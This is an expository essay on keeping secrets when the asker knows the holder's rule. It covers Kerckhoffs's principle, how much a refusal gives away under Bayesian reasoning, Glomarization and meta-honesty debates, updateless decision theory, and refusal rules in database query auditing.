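# Withholding Information When Others May Know Your Rule

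## What changes when the asker knows your rule

Withholding information means keeping a fact from someone who asks about it, whether by refusing to answer, staying silent, changing the subject or lying. Cryptographers, economists, lawyers and philosophers have all studied it, and all have had to ask how much protection remains once the asker knows the rule being followed. If a press office declines to comment only when a story is true, any reporter who has noticed the pattern can treat a refusal as confirmation, so the rule works only on reporters who haven't noticed it. Declining to comment on every story reveals nothing to either group, but the office then loses the chance to stop false stories by denying them.

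Suppose a friend asks, "What did you do last night?" The person with the information is the *holder*, and the person trying to learn it is the *asker*. Most nights the holder watched television and would happily say so, but occasionally the holder did something private, such as interviewing for a job at a rival firm. The holder's *decision rule*, or *policy*, specifies what the holder says for each combination of what the holder knows and what the asker asks, including any randomising. Two examples are "Tell the truth unless there is something to hide, and then refuse" and "Refuse every time".

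A rule for withholding information also covers situations that didn't happen. If the holder refuses to say how they spent the evening, the meaning of that refusal depends on what they would have said if they had just watched television. The asker can't tell this from the refusal alone, so they have to know the rule or guess it.

An asker might learn the secret, the rule, or the result of any random draw the rule uses. Suppose the holder rolls a hundred-sided die out of sight each morning, and refuses to say what they did the night before if the night was private or the die shows a 1. A friend who knows this rule still can't tell whether a given refusal came from the die or from a private night. But if the friend also saw the die land on 57, a refusal tells them the night was private. So the holder can explain the rule to everybody, provided the die roll stays hidden along with the secret.

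A *robust policy* is a rule that protects information just as well when the asker knows the rule. An *exploitable policy* may work well against the askers the holder actually meets, but it works less well against one who knows the policy.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic statement of the robust approach comes from military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for any cipher that an army means to use for years. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, the short changeable setting that the correspondents share, still has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs was objecting to systems whose tables, code dictionaries or machines also had to stay secret, because an army has to hand those to many people. Even if all of them were honest,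 he wrote, any battle in which one of them took part could compromise the system.

In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version of the principle, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys only and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. They don't have to make it public. An army can keep its cipher machine in a locked room and still follow the principle, so long as it chose a machine that would remain secure if the enemy had one too. Whether to publish a robust rule is a separate decision. Petitcolas also argues more generally that any secret is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A habit of going quiet when embarrassed is much harder to replace than a die roll.

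Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* makes the same assumption in its mathematical model of secrecy. The enemy knows every possible enciphering and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. Shannon conceded that real codebreakers often know less, and defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since people who use a system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. He also pointed out that the keys the sender might have drawn matter to the enemy as much as the real one, because only those other possibilities give the system any secrecy. Similarly, a refusal keeps a secret from an asker who knows the rule only because the holder would also have refused on ordinary nights.

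The analogy with ciphers breaks down in one way that favours the holder, because a refusal has no intended recipient who must decode it. Someone sending a message in cipher needs a key so that a friend can recover the message, and has to protect that key. The holder can give the same response to every question, which leaves no random draw to hide.

### What a refusal gives away

Refusing only when there is something to hide fails against an asker who knows the rule, and Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) shows how badly. Take a holder with something to hide on 1 day in 100, who refuses on every one of those days and never lies. Let *r* be the share of all days on which the holder refuses. Then

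P(secret | refusal) = P(refusal | secret) × P(secret) / P(refusal) = 1 × 0.01 / *r*

If the holder refuses only on secret days, *r* is 0.01 and each refusal reveals that there is a secret. Also refusing on some innocent days weakens this evidence, but more slowly than people tend to expect. Out of 10,000 days, 100 are secret days and 9,900 are innocent. A holder who refuses on 2% of all days refuses 200 times, including on all 100 secret days, so half of the refusals still cover a secret.

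| Share of all days refused | Innocent days refused | Chance that a refusal hides a secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 100% |
| 2% | 1 in 99 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 in 11 | 10% |
| 50% | about 1 in 2 | 2% |
| 100% | all | 1% |

The 1-in-100 case comes from the *Glomarization FAQ* (2023), an online defence of honest refusal, which treats refusing 2% of the time as enough to hide the secret days and 10% as extra safe. Neither rate is enough if the asker knows the rule, because a refusal multiplies the asker's suspicion by fifty at 2% and by ten at 10%.

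When this holder answers, the asker can be certain that there is nothing to hide. The asker's suspicion must average 1% over all days whatever the holder does, so a holder who seldom refuses concentrates all of it on a few days, including every day when there is a secret.

Whether 10% suspicion is low enough depends on what the asker would do about it. A friend who is 10% sure of a job interview will probably let it go, but an employer might not. If the holder knows that an asker will act only when suspicion exceeds some level *t*, the holder needs to refuse on at least 0.01/*t* of all days, which is one day in five when *t* is 5%. This policy is robust even though it leaks some information, because an asker who knows it exactly still has no reason to act.

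Shannon's own standard was stricter. He called secrecy perfect when seeing the message does not change the enemy's probabilities. In this case, the only rule that meets this standard without ever lying or admitting the secret is to refuse every time. Always refusing works by *pooling*, which means giving the same response in secret and innocent cases so that the response doesn't show which case it is. A liar can pool too, by claiming every morning to have stayed in. A pooled refusal to confirm or deny is called a *Glomar response*, after a ship the CIA wanted to keep secret.

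The *meta-inference* is what an asker learns from a refusal by knowing the holder's rule for refusing. Many people never draw it. A *naive asker* does not correctly infer what a refusal or a silence implies, and might attribute it to tiredness or a private nature. Refusing only when there is something to hide works very well against such an asker. If the holder has something to hide on one day in 100, they can talk freely on the other 99, and the asker will think nothing of the one refusal.

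### How likely must a reader be?

The choice between a robust policy and an exploitable one depends on the *reading probability*, *q*, which is the chance that the asker knows the holder's rule and acts on it. A friend who sees through the refusal but is too polite to act on it does the holder no harm, so that case doesn't count toward *q*.

Suppose we score each policy by how well things turn out for the holder, counting both the privacy kept and any goodwill lost. The exploitable policy scores *N* against an asker who does not know it and *C* against one who does. The robust policy scores *R* against both. Assume that *N* > *R* > *C*. *N* is greater than *R* because robust policies have drawbacks in ordinary life. Someone who refuses all the time is, as *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* says, a terrible friend.

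The exploitable policy pays (1 − *q*)*N* + *qC* on average, and the robust policy pays *R*. Setting one against the other and rearranging, the robust policy is better when

*q* > (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − *C*)

With *N* = 10, *R* = 6 and *C* = −10, the threshold is 4/20, or 0.2. The exploitable policy averages 8 at *q* = 0.1, which beats the robust policy's 6. The two policies tie at *q* = 0.2, and the exploitable policy's average falls to 0 at *q* = 0.5.

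The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is for the holder if the asker infers the secret. If the holder has little to lose and *C* is 2, the exploitable policy is better until *q* reaches 0.5. If exposure would be ruinous and *C* is −90, the robust policy is better even when there is only a 4% chance that the asker knows the rule. So a person may reasonably be careless about birthday presents but strict about a friend's medical history, even with the same askers.

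The *price of transparency* is the holder's payoff when the rule is secret minus the payoff when it is known. In the example, it is 20 for the exploitable policy and zero for the robust one. A strategy's *exploitability*, a term from game theory, is the equilibrium value minus the strategy's payoff against an opponent's best reply. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the equilibrium value is the player's payoff there. If the robust policy's payoff of 6 is the equilibrium value, and *C* is the holder's payoff against the best reply, the exploitable policy has an exploitability of 6 − *C* = 16.

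Game theorists have studied quantities close to *q*. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, study players who hold different beliefs about how likely the opponent is to find out their randomised strategy. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, consider security patrols, such as checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. They weight the defender's payoff by the probability that the attacker observes how the defender randomises, and they note that in practice defenders are often unsure whether attackers can. Their attacker is a harder case than the friend, though, because he reasons about what a sensible defender would do even when he can't see the defender's strategy. Much of the reason *N* is large in everyday life is that many askers don't reason this way at all, so *N* depends on the people asking and nobody can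 derive it from the rule.

### Repeated questions and published rules

The threshold treats *q* as fixed, but in practice using a rule tends to raise it. Kerckhoffs also set his standard by how much a method would be used. He thought many ingenious tricks would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short while, but his six requirements were for a method that has to serve an army indefinitely. He added that once the enemy has broken one dispatch, they can immediately read every later one in the same key.

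Even a small chance of exposure adds up over repeated uses, so an exploitable rule that works well in one conversation can be a poor choice for a long relationship. If each use carries a 2% chance of exposing the rule, the chance that the asker knows it after twelve uses is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 0.215, which is above the threshold of 0.2 in the worked example.

Sometimes a single answer is enough to reveal the holder's rule. Shannon observed that a codebreaker who doesn't know which type of cipher he is facing can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability. A friend can likewise give each of the holder's possible rules a probability. Say the friend thinks it equally likely that the holder refuses only when hiding something and that the holder always refuses. If the holder has a secret 1% of the time, the chance of a secret after the first refusal is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99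 × 0.5), or about 2%, so the existence of people who always refuse gives the holder good cover. But if the holder then answers one morning by describing an evening of television, the friend can rule out "always refuses" and conclude from the next refusal that the holder is hiding something.

The usual models of security patrols assume that an attacker can observe the defender repeatedly and learn how often she takes each action (Conitzer 2016, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*). In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) used the same idea to explain why soldiers prize secrecy while many computer security experts distrust it. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can probe easily and often, as they can with a firewall or mass-market software.

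*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), gives the example of a pit in a garden path, hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but after that he knows where it is and can tell his friends or post the location on the internet. If the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, even a map that was accurate last week won't help. The trespassers may know that the owner follows this rule, but they still don't know where the pits are now.

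Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past without learning that it exists. A refusal falls between the two because the asker sees it but doesn't learn whether it hid anything unless the truth comes out later. Spouses and colleagues often do learn the truth later, so they can compare it with old refusals and work out the rule much faster than a stranger can.

Publishing a rule can change what askers do, which in turn changes *R*. In another of Swire's examples, would-be attackers who can see a high wall can judge the defences and decide whether to attack. A friend who knows that the holder never discusses evenings may stop asking, which spares the holder awkward refusals, but may ask the holder's flatmate instead.

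Publishing a rule can even benefit the person who follows it. This requires *commitment*, which means visibly binding oneself to a rule before the other side acts. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the first player chooses between two moves and the second player chooses among four. If the second player sees the first bind herself to a particular move, he has a reply worth 10 to him and 9 to her. If he can't see her choice, he avoids that reply, because she could then gain a point by switching moves and leave him with nothing. He chooses safer moves instead, and she gets 0.5 on average, which is 8.5 less than when he sees her commit.

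## Arguments from cases: can an honest person keep a secret?

A holder who is willing to lie can pool easily by giving the same dull account of every evening. Someone who wants to stay honest has to rely on refusing to answer. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that consistent refusal works only on a few narrow subjects. Yudkowsky writes about AI and decision theory and founded LessWrong, the discussion site where most of the replies to his essay appeared. He had long followed what he calls the wizard's code, after the wizards in an Ursula Le Guin novel, who may withhold the truth but never say anything false.

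In his example, he spends a night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents. The next day a friend asks what he was doing, and he replies that he can't confirm or deny anything. If he talks freely on other days, this refusal reveals that he has something to hide. So in theory he should also refuse on ordinary days, to protect his "counterfactual selves", the versions of him who were hiding someone. But for almost any question, some counterfactual self has a reason to conceal the answer, so a person who protected them all could answer almost nothing.

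He also has a practical objection. The agents who come to the door know nothing about his past refusals, and he expects that they "will probably not be very impressed" by this one. This would be true even if he had managed to refuse every question for twenty years.

Refusal does work, in his view, for questions such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons, or whether he secretly wrote a certain anonymous novel. Most listeners will accept that he has a standing policy of not answering them. These questions are also easy to recognise in advance, and hardly anyone needs an answer to them in daily life, so someone keeping such a secret can refuse every time with little inconvenience.

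### Being honest about when you would lie

Nearly everyone agrees that it is right to lie to the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, about Jews hidden in the attic. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a code other than "never say anything false" that an honest person could keep without exception. His proposal, which he named meta-honesty, is that a person should not lie when a normal, highly honest person wouldn't, and should be absolutely truthful when asked in what circumstances they would lie or mislead. He insists that this does not permit people to lie as long as they admit to the habit, because they should be ready to defend every exception in public. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gives a sample answer of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind: yes, I might state outright falsehoods to free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned.

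A friend who knows when someone would lie can work out how far to trust their answers. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't lie about having gone to see a film. If he had been on a date that the other person wanted kept quiet, he would say "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was last night." If he had been hiding a fugitive, he would lie and say he had stayed at home. Suppose the friend initially thinks there is a 90% chance he stayed at home, 8% that he saw a film, 1% that he was on a secret date and 1% that he was hiding a fugitive. When he says he stayed at home, the friend can rule out the film and the date. The odds of home against fugitive are still 90 to 1, so the chance of a fugitive is 1/91, or about 1.1%. A friend who didn't know the rule would probably not consider a fugitive at all.

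The lie is robust here because he gives the same answer whether or not there is a fugitive, and he loses almost nothing by telling people about the exception. Refusing to answer reveals to the friend that there is a secret. He accepts that for a date, where only the details need protecting. He also admits that the lie is still deception, because even a friend who has discussed the code at length won't always have the exception in mind.

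Asking when someone would lie can reveal the facts. If an innocent person cheerfully answers "Would you lie about having robbed a bank?" and a guilty one squirms, the asker learns who robbed the bank. Yudkowsky's safeguard is for everyone who uses the code, guilty or innocent, to consistently decline hypothetical questions that come too close to real events, or answer a more abstract version. His own reply to the bank question is that either he robbed one and thinks it fine to lie about that, or he wouldn't ordinarily rob a bank and needs to hear more about the strange circumstances that drove him to it. Someone using the code can also declare that they "irrevocably worry" about the question, which ends the conversation. An asker who keeps pressing after that has broken the rules, and the person being asked may lie.

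This brings back the consistent refusal he rejected for everyday questions. He thinks it can work here because questions about one's own honesty are a narrow class, like questions about submarines.

In the essay's hardest case, an armed Gestapo officer who has read it asks Yudkowsky whether he is the sort of person who would lie about having Jews in his attic. Yudkowsky answers that he would certainly lie to assassins if he were hiding the Führer, and that what the officer is really asking about is exactly as true of him as of the officer. The officer orders a search of the attic. He says that if Yudkowsky had sworn he would never lie about such a thing, he would have sent twice as many men and detained him, because a loyal citizen who understood the code would also have refused to answer.

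The evasive answer did what a robust policy can do and left the officer exactly as suspicious as before, but he was already suspicious enough to search the house. Yudkowsky's code told him to end the conversation, but in the story he bends his rules because he is afraid of being shot. He is willing to lose in this case because he expects that nobody will ever meet an officer who has read the essay, and he would lie to an ordinary officer who hasn't.

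He seems to be right that such questions are rare, judging by the experience of one person who adopted the code. In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), a LessWrong user reports that people almost never asked when they would lie. Most who did were playing a game, with questions like "would you tell me if you murdered someone?", and the user could recall only one serious question. On about four occasions, someone clearly took the user's word more seriously because of the policy. The user values all the known benefits at less than a thousand dollars and wouldn't recommend the code to most people.

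The user also had trouble predicting their own lies, many of which turned out to be habitual, so they tended to give noncommittal answers about hypothetical cases. That makes the published rule less informative than it sounds. This is one person's account, from a social circle where people have heard of meta-honesty, and the user found meta-honesty of little use in other circles. Still, the account suggests that the reading probability can stay low even when the holder offers to explain the rule to anyone who asks.

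### Answers that are true either way

*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* responds directly to the claim that there are too many possible selves. In its example, someone is asked "Did you get to sleep early last night?" and replies that either they slept early or they would rather not say what they did. This is true whether they slept early or did something they want to keep private, so an honest person can give this answer every day and still share most of their life.

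The wording of the second half matters. If it were "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", a friend who found out that the holder had been up late could conclude that the holder had done something they wanted to hide. Close friends could also agree in advance to treat the second half as implied in every statement they make about their lives.

For this to work against a friend who knows the rule, the holder also has to choose the first half carefully. Suppose that one night in 100 is private, and that the holder sleeps early on nine of the other 99. If the holder always says "I slept early, or…" after a private night, the friend hears that sentence about ten nights in 100, one of them private, so the suspicion is 10%. If the holder instead picks the cover story at random, in proportion to how often each kind of ordinary evening happens, the suspicion stays at 1% whatever they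 say. A liar who wants to pool has to do the same thing, because the cover story protects the secret and the "or" only makes the sentence true.

The post also suggests a method for people willing to lie a little. Each morning the holder rolls a hundred-sided die and tells friends that if it came up 1, or if there is something to conceal, they may lie about the day before. Then they answer the question normally. A commenter objected that this makes people wonder which is more likely, a one-in-a-hundred roll or a speaker with something to hide, and that people with things to hide are the most likely to adopt such a policy. Another pointed out that the die helps only if rolling it was already a habit before the first day the person wanted to lie.

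The die helps less here than it did with refusals. If the holder says "I slept early" every morning, the friend hears the same words with or without a die. The die matters only when the friend catches the holder in a lie. A false answer would prove that there was a secret if there were no die, but if the holder really does lie whenever the die shows a 1, about half of all false answers come from innocent nights. The drawback, which the commenter who warned against starting late also noted, is that there is less reason to trust the holder's word, even if they never in fact lie.

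The "or" answer has the same problem among friends. One commenter had caught a close friend lying about an evening, and the lie contributed to the end of the friendship. The commenter wondered whether agreeing to allow "or" answers would have saved it, guessed that it probably wouldn't have, and added that they would value a friendship less if it came with such a convention. The "or" answer also doesn't answer the practical objection, because federal agents who hear "either I was asleep, or I don't want to tell you" will take it as badly as a plain refusal.

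### Which possible selves are worth protecting?

The strict rule in the *Glomarization FAQ* is to refuse to answer any question if one of the possible answers, if true, would be something to conceal. Yudkowsky's problem applies to this rule, because one possible answer to "What did you do today?" is "I stole your car," so the rule would require refusing that question. The FAQ therefore replaces the rule with weighing the pros and cons across the possible cases.

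In one case, the police are looking for someone who urinated in public with a bag over his head. If the holder did it, admitting it could mean a fine or possibly jail. If the holder didn't, a truthful "no" would make the police like them a little more. The possible punishment outweighs that small benefit, so the holder refuses to answer, guilty or not. In the other case, the holder has won a million-dollar lottery that excludes Canadians, and must give an address to collect. Telling the truth would lose a holder in Canada a little privacy but gain a holder elsewhere a million dollars, so the holder tells the truth wherever they live.

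The FAQ adds that probabilities should count too. Let *p* be the chance that the true answer is the damaging one, *C* the cost of admitting it, and *B* the benefit of giving the innocent answer when it is true. Always answering truthfully beats always refusing when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*

With *p* at 1%, refusing is better only if exposure would do more than 99 times as much harm as an innocent answer does good. This is a good reply to the argument from too many possible selves, which treats any possible self with something to hide as reason enough to refuse, however unlikely that self is and however little it has to lose. Under the FAQ's rule, most of these selves are too unlikely or have too little to lose to justify refusing, so the holder can talk about television.

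LessWrong's *Consistent Glomarization* narrows the questions the holder should refuse in a different way, to those where the *asker* thinks it likely enough that the holder has something to hide. In its example, a witness refuses to say whether she slept with a man in New York, refuses again about Chicago, and then answers "No" about Miami. She should have refused all three questions, because the lawyer already suspects an affair. The holder can just answer a friend who is making small talk and suspects nothing.

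Neither version helps much with the fugitive. The chance of hiding one is tiny, but somebody's freedom is at stake, so refusing to answer may still be worthwhile on balance, and the agents at the door will take a refusal as a confession. The FAQ still rules out lying, because a person who sometimes lies can no longer make promises that others trust. In a 2024 addendum, the writer concedes that the hard part has been sticking to the policy. He or she sometimes got caught up in the moment and told the truth, and recommends saying, "Oops, I should have been Glomarizing earlier."

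*Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* says people can have only two of three things: honesty, privacy, and normal conversations, in which they refuse only some of the questions that a perfect policy would have them refuse. Anyone who wants both honesty and privacy has to refuse all of those questions. Since normal people want normal conversations, the post treats imperfect refusal as given, which leaves a choice between honesty and privacy.

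A commenter replied that one can compromise on each, and guessed that 80% honesty with 80% perfect refusal would probably preserve 80% of one's privacy. The figures aren't literal, but partial refusal does give partial protection. Yudkowsky's code is a similar compromise. He gives up a little honesty, in rare cases that he is willing to defend, to keep his privacy and his ability to chat.

### Misleading without lying

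All of these schemes take a lot of effort to avoid false statements. Davis (2019), in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful...*, replies that this matters less than it seems, since people can also mislead each other with true statements. One of the comments on the "or" answer describes a woman in early pregnancy at a wedding. A friend noticed that she wasn't having her usual drink and asked if she was pregnant. She smiled, said "yep", and took a sip of beer. The friend concluded that she probably wasn't pregnant.

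Zack Davis's own example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has embarrassed it. Davis imagines the young scientist who has to draft the statement. The alloy has passed every test, but the scientist is worried about his career, so he writes that a sudden fissure may possibly appear after heavy use. He checks whether this is literally true, and it is, because almost anything is possible. He writes the rest of the statement the same way, and this series of true sentences misleads the public into believing that the metal is dangerous.

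Davis remarks that a reader who knew about the institute's corruption might conclude the opposite, that the metal must be very good if this is the worst the institute could come up with. So misleading by selection is an exploitable policy, like selective refusal, because it depends on readers not knowing how the writer chose the facts. Davis thinks it usually works anyway, because people trust an institution that calls itself scientific.

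He worries that a strict ban on false statements may even train people in this kind of deception. Someone who has a strong motive to deceive, but is forbidden only to lie, will look for the nearest method the rule allows. He grants that the rule limits what an enemy can do, since someone who can only pick out damaging truths is less dangerous than someone who can make up damaging claims. But he doubts that much will come of "clever logic puzzles about implausibly sophisticated Nazis."

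This is a fair criticism of the wizard's code and a weaker one of meta-honesty. Yudkowsky's rule requires the holder to be truthful about when they would lie *or mislead*, so the scientist would have to admit, if asked, that he writes slanted reports under pressure. But hardly anyone asks such questions. Davis's point also does not solve the original problem. A holder hiding a fugitive in the attic may not think of a misleading truth in time when agents at the door ask a yes-or-no question. Yudkowsky worries that codes of literal truth favour people who are quick with words.

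### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

In the police case, an innocent person could honestly say they didn't commit the crime. Under the FAQ's policy, they would refuse to answer anyway and put up with the suspicion. A person might well choose that policy before knowing whether they will have something to hide, but once they know they are innocent, answering "no" looks better.

Decision theorists disagree about what a rational person does at that point. Causal decision theory, which standard game theory uses, recommends the act with the best consequences given everything the agent now knows. Updateless decision theory recommends acting on the policy that looked best before the agent learned which situation they were in. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the computer scientist Wei Dai first described it on LessWrong in August 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless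 Decision Theory*, states it formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E*, *U*(*E*) is how good a history is, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight that the agent gives to that history if it implements *f*. The agent picks the mapping *f*\* with the highest total. Only then does it look at its actual input *X*, and it does whatever *f*\* prescribes for *X*. A mapping of this kind is what a holder's decision rule is, with "I have a secret" and "I have none" among the inputs.

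The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced a few months before Dai's post. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, so an agent following causal decision theory keeps the money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An innocent person who refuses to answer the police is in a similar position, because they give up something real to benefit a possible self who had something to hide.

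Functional decision theory reaches similar conclusions from a different starting point. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may also have run in their heads, and recommends the output that has the best results wherever the procedure is run. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes an objection that critics raise. You must take one of two boxes, and you can see a live bomb in the left one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put it there because he predicted that you would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and being blown up, because people disposed to do that almost never find a bomb in it. Committing to this disposition in advance seems good, but acting on it when you can see the bomb seems terrible.

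The *Glomarization FAQ* mentions this kind of reasoning and sets it aside as unnecessary. A person who has never committed a crime may still have something to hide one day. If they answer "No" to the police until then and "I refuse to confirm or deny that" afterwards, the police can infer from the change that something has just happened. Refusing now protects a future self who may actually exist, which is consistent with causal decision theory. The argument works when the same asker, or someone who shares information with them, will ask again. It gives no reason to refuse a stranger who knows the holder's rule, will never return and will never tell anyone. To justify refusing that stranger, an innocent holder would need updateless reasoning or a prior commitment to the rule.

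Updateless reasoning has a limit here, because a possible self gains from an innocent refusal only if the asker takes the holder's rule into account. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes these theories as meant for problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any input, including inputs it didn't receive. In other problems, updateless and ordinary choice recommend the same thing, so whether they can differ about keeping a secret depends on the asker.

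Suppose that a holder has a secret with probability *p*, that refusing on an innocent day costs *c* in goodwill, and that *G* is what the holder saves on a secret day if the asker doesn't infer the secret. With probability *q* the asker knows the rule and acts on it, and otherwise the asker attaches no meaning to a refusal. Then refusing every day is better than refusing only on secret days when

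*qpG* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If *p* is 1%, *c* is 1 and *G* is 1,000, the holder should start refusing on innocent days once *q* passes about 0.1. If *q* is zero, the left side is zero, so refusing on innocent days is only a loss, however much the secret is worth. An updateless agent, choosing its policy before knowing whether there was a secret, would reach the same conclusion. So it is not rational to refuse on innocent days to protect one's possible selves if the asker doesn't model them.

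The two objections to consistent refusal therefore concern different people. The worry about too many possible selves applies to a friend who knows the holder's habits well enough to infer something from a refusal. The agents at the door don't know those habits, so they judge a refusal by what they believe about people in general. Suppose they think that guilty people refuse half the time and innocent people once in a thousand, and that there is a 1% chance of a fugitive in this house. After a refusal they will put the chance at about 83%, regardless of how the holder has behaved before. An innocent holder who refuses will bring on a search without having protected anybody. If the agents first interview the holder's friends and hear about the years of refusing to discuss evenings, they can instead judge the refusal by the holder's own rule.

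## Proofs: refusing, lying and randomising under a known rule

Database researchers usually assume that the asker knows the holder's rule completely (*q* = 1), and then prove what the asker could work out. They can prove this because a program follows its rule exactly, which a tired or embarrassed person may not do.

### How a refusal leaks

Suppose a holder keeps a database of private numbers, such as salaries. Askers may request totals and maximums, but the holder must not let them work out any one person's number. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example credited to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. An asker requests the sum of three numbers and gets 15. The asker then requests the largest of the three, and the holder refuses.

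The largest of three numbers that sum to 15 must be at least 5. If it were 7, the holder could safely answer, because the asker would learn that somebody's number is 7 but not whose. Only a maximum of 5 would reveal anyone's number, because then all three numbers have to be 5. An asker who knows that the holder refuses only when the answer would reveal someone's number can therefore work out from a refusal that all three are 5.

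This holder combined the true answer with the earlier answer, checked whether the two together gave away anyone's number, and refused because they did. The same check works well in an offline audit, where someone reviews questions already answered to see if the answers revealed too much. It fails as a rule for deciding what to answer, because the decision then depends on the true answer and the asker sees the decision.

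A refusal can also expose values later, when the asker combines it with another answer. In another of Nissim's examples, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the asker must not learn any of them to within about one unit. The asker requests the sum of the first two numbers, and the holder refuses. The asker concludes that both numbers are almost 0 or both are almost 100, since any other sum would have left a wide range for each. Next the asker requests the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be near 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1, and the third lies between 49 and 50. A holder who checks only past answers, and not past refusals, will find no reason to withhold the 50.

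### Deciding without looking at the data

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim solved this with *simulatable auditing* in *Denials leak information* (2014), the journal version of a 2005 paper. The auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, may use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The asker has all of these too, so they could run a copy of the auditor and predict every refusal. A refusal therefore tells them nothing new about the data.

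The auditor considers every database that fits the answers so far. If the true answer in any of them would give away someone's number, it refuses. After giving a sum of 15, it therefore always refuses to give the maximum, because the maximum could be 5. The strict rule in the *Glomarization FAQ* is similar, except that here "possible" means consistent with what the asker already knows.

The drawback is that the holder refuses many harmless questions. If the three numbers are 1, 6 and 8, giving the maximum would do no harm, and the same goes for every set of three except 5, 5 and 5. In other cases, refusing rarely withholds a harmless answer. Suppose the asker knows that the larger of Ann's and Bob's numbers is 9, and asks for the larger of Ann's and Carol's. An answer of 4 would reveal that Bob's number is 9, because Ann's would be at most 4. An answer of 12 would reveal that Carol's is 12.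 Only an answer of exactly 9 would be safe.

Under the strict rule, the auditor can't answer any question about yes-or-no data. If an asker wants to know how many of 50 patients have a disease, the auditor has to refuse because an answer of 50 or 0 would reveal everyone's status, and the same is true of any other group. Shmatikov points out that this seems to be a reason for the auditor to look at the actual values, which is what caused the leak. Kenthapadi and colleagues also offered a standard based on probabilities. A breach occurs under it when the answers greatly change the asker's probability that a number lies in some small interval. They proved that a simulatable auditor can handle questions about sums under this standard.

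Privacy does not require the holder to ignore the data completely when deciding whether to refuse. In the example with the sum of 15, the holder could announce that they will refuse to give the maximum whenever it is 6 or less, and answer otherwise. From a refusal, the asker would learn that each number is between 3 and 6, but not any exact value. This rule depends on the true answer, but the holder also refuses in enough harmless cases to hide the dangerous one. When judging later questions, the holder must account for what earlier refusals revealed. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditing method that does this for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

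The same leak appears when the holder limits how confident the asker may become. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a rule of refusing to answer if the answer would lead the asker to give the actual secret a probability above 15%. Suppose the secret is an age, the asker thinks every age from 20 to 39 is equally likely, and the question is whether the age is between 25 and 27. "Yes" would leave three ages at about 33% each, over the limit. "No" would leave 17 ages at about 6% each. A holder who checks only the actual age will refuse only when the answer is yes, so the asker can infer from a refusal that the answer is yes. To prevent this, the holder must check the limit for every possible secret, and so refuse this question whatever the age.

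### Building the refusal table

Many secrets are facts rather than numbers, and *controlled query evaluation* is the branch of database theory that deals with them. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in 1983, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied lying in 1995. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002) brought both into one framework, which also accounts for whether the asker knows what the holder is protecting.

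The holder begins with a list of *potential secrets*, such as "this applicant has cancer", which the asker must not learn if they are true. If the applicant doesn't have cancer, the asker may learn that. The holder also keeps a log of everything the asker is assumed to know, including background knowledge and past answers. Before each reply, a program called a *censor* checks whether the asker could deduce a potential secret by combining the reply with what is in the log.

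The obvious rule is to refuse when the true answer would reveal a secret and otherwise to answer. This is the press office that declines to comment only on true stories, and it fails in the same way. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, explain how to repair it when the asker knows both the list of secrets and the censor's program. For any yes-or-no question, the censor works out which of the two answers would reveal a secret, giving four cases:

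| Answers that would reveal a secret | True answer is yes | True answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Both | refuse | refuse |
| Only "yes" | refuse | refuse (added) |
| Only "no" | refuse (added) | refuse |
| Neither | "yes" | "no" |

The asker knows the secrets and their own log, so they can work out which row a question belongs to. If that row contained just one refusal, a refusal would reveal the true answer. The two added refusals prevent this. The holder therefore refuses if either possible answer would reveal a secret, whichever answer is true. The only exception is when the asker can already deduce the answer, in which case the holder may as well give it.

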